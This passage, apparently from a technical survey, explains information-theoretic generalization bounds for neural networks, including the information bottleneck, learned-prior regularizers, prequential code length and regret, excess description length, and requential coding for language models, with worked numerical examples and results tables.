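expected gap ≤ √(2D/n) + √((K − 1)/(2n))

At D = 1,000 this gives 0.21 instead of 0.40. The group's later papers quote the original bound without its leading 2. The original proof doesn't support that version, but the version gives 0.20 at D = 1,000, which is close to the sharper result.

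### The information bottleneck

The best-known method for learning compressed representations is the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced around 2000. It looks for a representation that maximizes

I(U; Y) − β · I(U; X)

so it rewards information about the label Y and penalizes information about the input X. The penalty has an interpretation in terms of coding. By the covering lemma, I(U; X) nats per input are enough to send representations that are statistically equivalent to the real ones. This encouraged the belief that a small I(U; X) guarantees a small generalization gap.

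The problem is that this description takes the encoder as given, even though training chooses it. An encoder could memorize the label of every training input and output only that label, 0 or 1. Its representation would contain at most one bit about the input, however many random labels the encoder had memorized. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang and colleagues credit Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues with a counterexample of this kind.

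Sefidgaran and colleagues add two objections. An earlier bound based on I(U; X) contains a term proportional to the number of possible representations divided by √n, and even 64 yes-or-no features give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible representations. I(U; X) also stays the same if we apply any one-to-one map to the representations, so it can't distinguish a simple arrangement from a tangled one. They present D as a measure that does reflect the encoder's structure.

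This last claim is doubtful. Scrambling the representations and the prior in the same way doesn't change D either, so the smallest possible D can't depend on how tangled the arrangement is. A preference for simple arrangements can only come from restricting the prior, for instance to bell-shaped distributions.

Type-III symmetry also removes the main advantage of a joint description. A threshold classifier's 20,000 predictions took only 9.9 nats to describe because the prior could use the order of the inputs. Here the representations move while the inputs stay fixed, so the prior can't use any regularity in how the representations depend on the inputs. If the prior draws the representations independently, its best choice for each class is the average of the encoder's output distributions over the images in that class. D is then exactly 2n times the information that a representation gives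 about its image beyond the label, I(U; X | Y), measured on the pooled examples. For an encoder with few possible outputs, no other symmetric prior makes D much smaller.

Suppose an encoder sorts the photographs in each of ten classes into two equal clusters, indoor and outdoor, using a simple rule fixed before training. The prior must cover every way of halving each class, so D is about 69,300 nats for n = 50,000, and the published bound on the expected gap is 3.3. But the decoder receives only 20 clusters, which it can label in 10²⁰ ways, so an Occam argument limits the gap to about 0.02. The encoder bound works well if each class forms a single cluster, because D can then be zero even for a perfect classifier. It is very loose when the representation contains other details, even if they are harmless.

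### A guarantee for the bottleneck, and the dispute over it

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, derive a bound for the bottleneck itself. If the encoder doesn't depend on the training data, they put the gap at roughly

√((I(U; X | Y) + 1)/n)

Conditioning on the label leaves out the information that a classifier needs, so this numerator can be small even for a very accurate classifier. For an encoder trained on the data set S, the bound also includes I(encoder; S), the information that the encoder contains about its training set. This term accounts for the memorizing encoder, which depends heavily on S even though its representations contain little information.

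The proof reduces both parts to finite lists. For a given label, about 2^I typical representations have nearly all the probability, where I is the conditional information in bits. The other list contains the likely encoders. Its size is exponential in I(encoder; S), and the proof takes a union bound over them.

Sefidgaran and colleagues object that I(encoder; S) may grow with n. But the theorem includes this term explicitly and limits it by assuming a finite set of encoders. The limit is too large to help much in practice: for the network with ten million 16-bit weights it is 111 million nats, so with 50,000 images the square root alone could be as large as 47.

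They also point out that the constants contain the entropy left in the representation given the input, and in the encoder given the training set. Adding these to the two information terms turns them into ordinary entropies. Adding them makes no difference if the encoder and its training are both deterministic, but randomized training can make the bound much larger.

Their most serious concern is that a factor in front of the square root may grow exponentially with the information. A simple example shows that the constants must include a dependence of this kind. The inputs fall into 10,000 equally likely cells, a fixed encoder reports the cell, and the labels are coin flips. With 10,000 training examples, a decoder that gives each cell its most common training label has a training error of about 16% and a population error of 50%, a gap of about 34 percentage points. The information is ln 10,000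 ≈ 9.2 nats, so the rough formula gives a gap of only 3 points.

Kawaguchi and colleagues present their result as an improvement on a 2019 conjecture with 2^I in the numerator, where I is again in bits. In the example, the conjectured formula gives about 71%, which is at least above the true gap. The linear formula describes how the gap falls as n grows for a fixed encoder, but it is misleading about how the gap depends on the amount of information.

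Yang and colleagues view the theorem more favourably, calling it the first rigorous generalization guarantee based on the information bottleneck. They also show that I(encoder; S) is at most the expected length of a code for the encoder's weights, so a network with a short weight description has a small encoder term. For ordinary networks, though, weight descriptions are usually far too long for this bound to be useful.

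The theorem identifies a term that the original bottleneck leaves out, the encoder's dependence on the training set, and experiments give some support for including it. Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared several estimates with the gap in the prediction loss. The estimate of I(U; X | Y), taken as the smallest value over the layers, had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap. Adding the encoder's dependence on the training set raised this to 0.85, although that dependence alone, measured for the whole network, reached only 0.29. The advantage nearly vanishes for rank correlations, where the combined measure scored 0.86 and plain I(U; X), averaged over layers, scored 0.85. These correlations measure how well the quantities rank networks, not how close the bound is to the gap.

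### Learned priors as regularizers

A common way to train with a bottleneck is the variational information bottleneck (VIB). For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate of the representation, and the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution they define. The penalty is the KL divergence of this distribution from a prior, a standard normal distribution that is the same for all images and stays fixed during training. Since type-III symmetry allows the prior to depend on labels and data, Sefidgaran and colleagues replaced the fixed prior with learned ones.

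Each class has five bell-shaped priors. After each batch, the method assigns every image to the closest prior for its label and moves that prior slightly toward the image's representation. The lossless version computes the penalty from the representations themselves, whereas the lossy version first adds noise to them. The decoder in the lossy version still receives the representations without that noise.

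The test used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for evaluation. A small encoder with four convolutional layers produced representations of 64 numbers, and the decoder was a single linear layer. Averaged over five runs, the best test accuracy was 62.5% with the standard prior, 64% with the lossless learned priors and 65% with the lossy ones.

This experiment tests a regularizer. It doesn't report a value for the bound or show how close the bound is to the actual gap. The penalty covers only the training images, because ghost images aren't available during training, and the slowly changing priors are only a partial substitute for them. Choosing the closest of five priors for each image also breaks exact type-III symmetry. A valid code would have to include the choice of prior, which takes up to ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats per image, but the bound allows only about 0.06.

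In 2025, Sefidgaran and colleagues replaced the single prior with a weighted mixture of bell curves for each class. Their method divides each image among the components, giving larger shares to components that have a high weight and lie close to the image's distribution. It then moves each component toward the images assigned to it. In the lossy version, the shares depend on the inner product between the image's mean and the component's mean, as in the attention mechanism of language models.

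The table gives the best test accuracy for each regularizer, averaged over five runs.

| Encoder and data set | No penalty | VIB | Closest learned prior | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 62.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Small convolutional network, USPS digits | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| Small convolutional network, INTEL scenes | 75.6% | 75.9% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
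| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 82.9% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

The order is the same in every row, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison with no penalty slightly favors the regularizers, because each was tested with several values of β and the table shows only the result with the highest test accuracy.

The same paper sharpens the encoder bound by using the function h_D from the bound for the selector T. When there are no training errors, the main term shrinks as D/n instead of √(D/n). For D = 1,000, n = 50,000 and ten equally common classes, this term alone would limit the population error to about 3% if all quantities are in nats. A correction for unequal label counts roughly doubles the limit to 6%, although the paper describes this correction as negligible for large n.

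### Several encoders

*Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring* (Sefidgaran, Krasnowski and Zaidi, 2025) considers several encoders that each see a different view of the same object, such as pictures from separate cameras. The encoders can't communicate, and a central decoder combines their representations. The earlier bound still applies if D is the length of a joint description of all the representations.

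A joint description of the views is shorter than separate ones when the views overlap. Suppose two cameras each record whether a cat is sitting or standing, with both poses equally common. Describing the two readings separately takes 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 nats, but if they always agree, a joint description takes only ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that encoders may benefit from extracting redundant information. A joint description includes that information only once, but a second reading that always agrees with the first gives the decoder no new information. Redundancy can therefore reduce the penalty without improving the fit to the labels.

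Their regularizer uses a mixture whose components each combine one bell curve per view, so it can learn which representations tend to occur together. The encoders send the server only their divergences from the components, and the server returns updated weights and gradients. In experiments with two to eight views, this method beat both training without a penalty and training with a separate VIB penalty for each view in every configuration.

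The paper also extends the bound to regression. Regression has no classes within which to swap representations, so the prior must be symmetric under all rearrangements. If the squared distance between any two targets is at most 1, the expected gap in squared error is at most √(8D/n) + √(2/n), or 0.41 for D = 1,000 and n = 50,000. The second term comes from chance variation in the average target, so compressing the representations can't reduce it.

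## Codes computed from the training data alone

The bounds so far are hard to apply to a single trained network. Describing its shuffled predictions requires a ghost sample, and estimating what they reveal about the selector requires dozens of training runs. Yang and colleagues propose a measure, the prequential regret, that needs neither. It comes from a method of transmitting the training labels in which each part of the training set serves as test data before the network trains on it.

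### The prequential code

"Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential". Alice has n training examples with their labels, and Bob has the same inputs in the same order but no labels. There are no test inputs, so unlike in Blum and Langford's game, Bob knows which inputs belong to the training set. The two agree beforehand on the network's architecture, its initial weights, the training procedure and a random seed. If they train on the same data, they will therefore get exactly the same network. They also divide the training set into blocks, and then proceed as follows:

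1. Alice sends the labels of the first block with a code that treats all classes equally.
2. Alice and Bob each train a network on the first block.
3. Alice codes the labels of the second block with this network's predictions. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Bob's copy gives the same probabilities, so he can decode the message.
4. Both train on the first two blocks, use the new network for the third block, and continue in this way to the end.

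Bob then has all the labels. He can train on them and obtain Alice's final network, although she never sent him a weight.

The table shows an invented example with 800 images in ten classes.

| Block | Labels | Code | Average bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | all classes equal | 3.32 | 332 |
| 2 | 100 | network trained on 100 images | 2.0 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | network trained on 200 images | 1.2 | 240 |
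| 4 | 400 | network trained on 400 images | 0.7 | 280 |

The whole message takes 1,052 bits, compared with 2,658 bits if every class were given equal probability throughout. A network that only memorizes labels wouldn't shorten the message, because it always has to predict labels it hasn't seen yet.

### How well networks compress labels

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several ways of sending the labels of MNIST (60,000 training images) and CIFAR-10 (50,000). When the sender transmits weights, the figures leave out the bits needed to encode the labels themselves.

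| Code | MNIST, in thousands of bits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, in thousands of bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equal | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

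The variational code describes each weight by a bell curve instead of an exact value. Its length is the KL divergence of these curves from a fixed prior, plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels, much as in a PAC-Bayes bound. Variational training minimizes this length directly, yet on MNIST the code was more than five times as long as the prequential one. Blier and Ollivier couldn't say why. The optimization may have been imperfect, or bell curves may be too crude a description of the good weight settings. (For the variational code on MNIST, the paper's text gives 24,100 bits and 95.5% accuracy, which differs slightly from its table.)

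The prequential code also has a weakness, because large networks predict badly after only a few examples. After 1,000 images, one CIFAR-10 network coded new labels in fewer bits than the equal code, but it needed 5,000 images to make up for the extra bits it had used on the early labels. Switching between models as more examples arrive reduces this excess. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) later improved on the published code lengths by large margins, by training networks continually on new examples while replaying earlier ones.

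These code lengths also bound the error rate. If the examples are independent, the expected code length of the next label is the population loss, in bits, of the predictor that encodes it. If we pick one of the successive predictors at random, with probability proportional to the number of labels it encoded, its expected population loss is the expected total code length divided by n. The expected error rate can't exceed this loss, because a wrong prediction means that the true label had a probability of at most 1/2 and took at least one bit to encode. If Blier and Ollivier's results are typical of repeated draws of the data, the bound is 6.8% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, which is slightly worse than guessing. The final network has trained on more data than the others and will usually be better, but the bound applies to it only if we assume that it is.

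### Regret

The regret is the length of the prequential message minus the number of bits that the final network would need for the same labels:

regret = prequential length − final network's code length

If the final network in the example codes the 800 labels at 0.05 bits each, it needs 40 bits. Bob would need only those 40 bits if he already had the final weights, but he needs 1,052 without them. The regret is the difference, 1,012 bits, and Blier and Ollivier therefore interpreted it as the information that the weights contain about the data. On a plot of the loss on each new label during training, the regret is the area between the curve and the final network's loss.

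This difference is not the length of an actual code for the weights, because nobody can recover the weights from 1,012 of the 1,052 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it isn't even a reliable upper limit. The full message describes both the labels and the network, but the final network's code for the labels may be longer than necessary, in which case we subtract too much.

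### Regret and the length of the weights

Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret does limit one particular description length. Hold the training inputs fixed and let the labels vary according to their true distribution. With a fixed seed, each set of labels leads to one setting θ of the weights, so the random labels define a probability distribution T over weight settings. Using T as the prior, the weights have a description length of −log₂ T(θ), and the theorem states that

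expected regret ≥ expected value of −log₂ T(θ)

Let P be the true probability of the training labels given the inputs, and let q be their probability given the inputs and the final weights. If only one set of labels could have led to these weights, q is 1. If many could have, it is smaller. Because training is deterministic, T(θ) · q = P, and therefore

−log₂ T(θ) = −log₂ P + log₂ q

No code has a shorter expected length than the one based on the true distribution, so the expected value of −log₂ P is at most the expected prequential length. The theorem assumes that the final network gives the training labels a probability of at least q, so log₂ q is at most the negative of the final network's code length. Adding these two upper bounds gives the regret. For randomized training, the mutual information between the weights and the labels, given the inputs, replaces the description length.

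The assumption about q requires the network to fit its labels almost perfectly, even though many other sets of labels would have produced exactly the same weights. This is unlikely in practice. Changing one label changes the gradients and almost always some of the weights, so q is close to 1, and an ordinary classifier never gives its training labels a probability of exactly 1. Dropping the assumption makes little difference, however. Given the inputs, the labels determine the weights, so the weights can't have more entropy than the labels, and the expected prequential length is at least the entropy of the labels. Without the assumption, we have to use the whole prequential length instead of the regret, or 1,052 bits instead of 1,012 in the example.

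A more serious problem is that this description length can be zero for a network that generalizes terribly. An example is the earlier learner that predicts "rain" for its training days and "dry" for all others, in a place where it rains every day. Anyone who has the training inputs knows their labels, and therefore the weights. Describing the weights takes no bits, yet the generalization gap is 1. The gap depends on which inputs were in the training set, and T takes this as given.

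### The cost of identifying the training set

Blum and Langford's theorem requires a code that does not depend on how the pooled examples are split into training and test sets, but T depends on the split. Yang and colleagues therefore make the split part of the message. Alice first tells Bob which inputs are training inputs, using a code that treats all splits equally, and then describes the weights using T. This combined code is fixed before anyone draws the split. Nobody could write it down, because T depends on the unknown distribution of the labels, but the proof only requires that the code exist.

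But identifying the split makes the message too long. With 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, it takes log₂ C(20,000, 10,000), or about 19,990 bits. For a network without training errors, the bound on the test error is roughly the message length in bits divided by 10,000, so it is already about 200% before we describe any weights.

The exact bucket calculation doesn't help either. Each split has probability 1/C(2n, n), and the theorem reserves a smaller probability for each message that identifies a split. It therefore can't rule out that the network gets every test example wrong, since at least one split would produce that result. The bound on the test error is 100% even if the regret is zero. The same holds when the two sets differ in size, and for the paper's version for randomized training.

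The bound would be loose even if identifying the split took no bits. The regret theorem is about an average, and converting it into a statement that holds with probability 1 − δ multiplies the expected regret by 2/δ. At δ = 0.1, a regret of 45,000 bits on CIFAR-10 would become 900,000 bits, or 18 bits per training image.

### Regret and the gap in experiments

Yang and colleagues don't report a value for their bound. Their experiments test whether networks with a higher regret have a larger generalization gap.

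For CIFAR-10, they reused Kawaguchi and colleagues' set-up of 540 residual networks trained on samples of 15,000 images. The networks had three depths, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and they ran each combination with four seeds on each of five samples. For CIFAR-100, they trained 99 networks on all 50,000 images and varied the depth, weight decay and dropout rate. They divided both training sets into up to 40 blocks of increasing size, and at each stage they continued training the network from the previous stage.

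On CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with both the gap in loss and the gap in classification error. The best earlier measure, a combined one from Kawaguchi and colleagues, reached 0.72 for the gap in error. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because Yang and colleagues copied the earlier figures from a paper whose networks were trained in the ordinary way instead of in blocks. The CIFAR-10 correlations also cover only networks with a training accuracy above 85%. On CIFAR-100, the correlations again exceeded 0.9. Three networks there had negative regret, which violates an assumption of the theory. Their weight decay was so strong that they classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly.

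Yang and colleagues describe the regret as computable from the training trajectory alone, but that trajectory must come from training on all the successive blocks. Under their published schedule, this takes roughly six times as much computation as one ordinary run. That is still far less than the 150 runs per training set size used in the experiments on the information in predictions.

### Excess description length

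*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), subtracts something different from the prequential length:

excess description length = prequential length − n × test loss

The test loss is the average number of bits that the final network uses to encode a label outside the training set, so measuring it requires held-out data. If the test loss is 0.5 bits in the example with 800 images, the excess description length is 1,052 − 800 × 0.5 = 652 bits.

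Subtracting the two definitions shows how this quantity is related to regret:

regret / n = (test loss − training loss) + excess description length / n

In the example, this is 1.265 = 0.45 + 0.815. Because the gap in loss is one of the two parts of the regret, the high correlations are much less surprising. When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, its gap in loss is essentially its loss on the test images, and its regret per example is its average loss on successive blocks of images it had not yet trained on. Both are held-out losses, measured on different images and at different stages of training.

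The experiments omit a natural comparison, the loss on the last block alone. For CIFAR-10, this block has about 1,800 images. An ordinary test-set bound at δ = 0.1 puts the population error of the network trained on the other 13,200 images within 3 percentage points of its error on this block.

The same equation gives a bound that doesn't require a code for the weights. If the expected excess description length is nonnegative, the expected gap in loss is at most the expected regret divided by n. Donoway and colleagues prove that this condition holds if no training step increases the expected population loss. In the example, the bound is 1.27 bits and the actual gap is 0.45 bits.

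The two measures differ most when a network memorizes. Suppose the 800 labels are random and the final network fits them perfectly. The prequential message takes at least 2,658 bits on average, all of which count as regret. Donoway and colleagues put the expected excess description length at zero, since nothing the network learned helps predict new labels. This holds only if the network's predictions on new inputs stay as uncertain as they were during training. If the network becomes more confident as it memorizes, its test loss rises and its excess description length can be negative.

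Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, had already objected that the regret counts memorized noise along with general patterns. They instead measured how much training shortens the prequential code for a fresh set of examples. For studying generalization, counting the general patterns is also a problem. A network that learns a difficult rule and then generalizes perfectly has no gap in loss, but it can have a large regret, all of it excess description length.

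Donoway and colleagues developed their measure to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a language model already had from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model. Their framework predicts that bringing out an existing ability takes little information, and that each additional example contributes less. When the ability is new, the information gained per example may increase at first.

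### A valid code for language models

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* also used regret as a substitute for the length of a model's description. For Pythia, a family of language models, the resulting bounds were looser than those from storing each weight in 4 bits. But the regret grew only roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so it should become smaller than the 4-bit description at around 20 to 30 billion weights. The regret-based bounds are not rigorous, because the regret isn't the length of a valid code.

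*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this code with one that is fixed in advance. Alice trains a teacher model on real text, and she and Bob start with identical copies of an untrained student. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate texts from a shared random seed. Alice picks one so that it is a random draw from the teacher's distribution and sends Bob its number, and both copies of the student train on that text. Sending the number takes slightly more than KL(teacher‖student) bits, for the same reason as in the covering lemma. Bob ends up with the trained student without seeing any of the real training data, so there is no training set to identify and the code is fixed in advance.

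For models with 100 million weights, the code length per token (a word or part of a word) was 10 to 100 times shorter than with the prequential code. For models with up to about a billion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, the bounds on the loss were tighter than 4-bit storage would give even if it could be done without reducing accuracy, and they tightened as the models grew. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass, because the description then grew faster than the training loss fell.

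Calculating the message's length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. Finding the right candidates could take exponentially longer, but the bound only requires that the code exist. The guarantee applies to the student, which learns only from text it generated itself, not to the teacher that trained on the real data.
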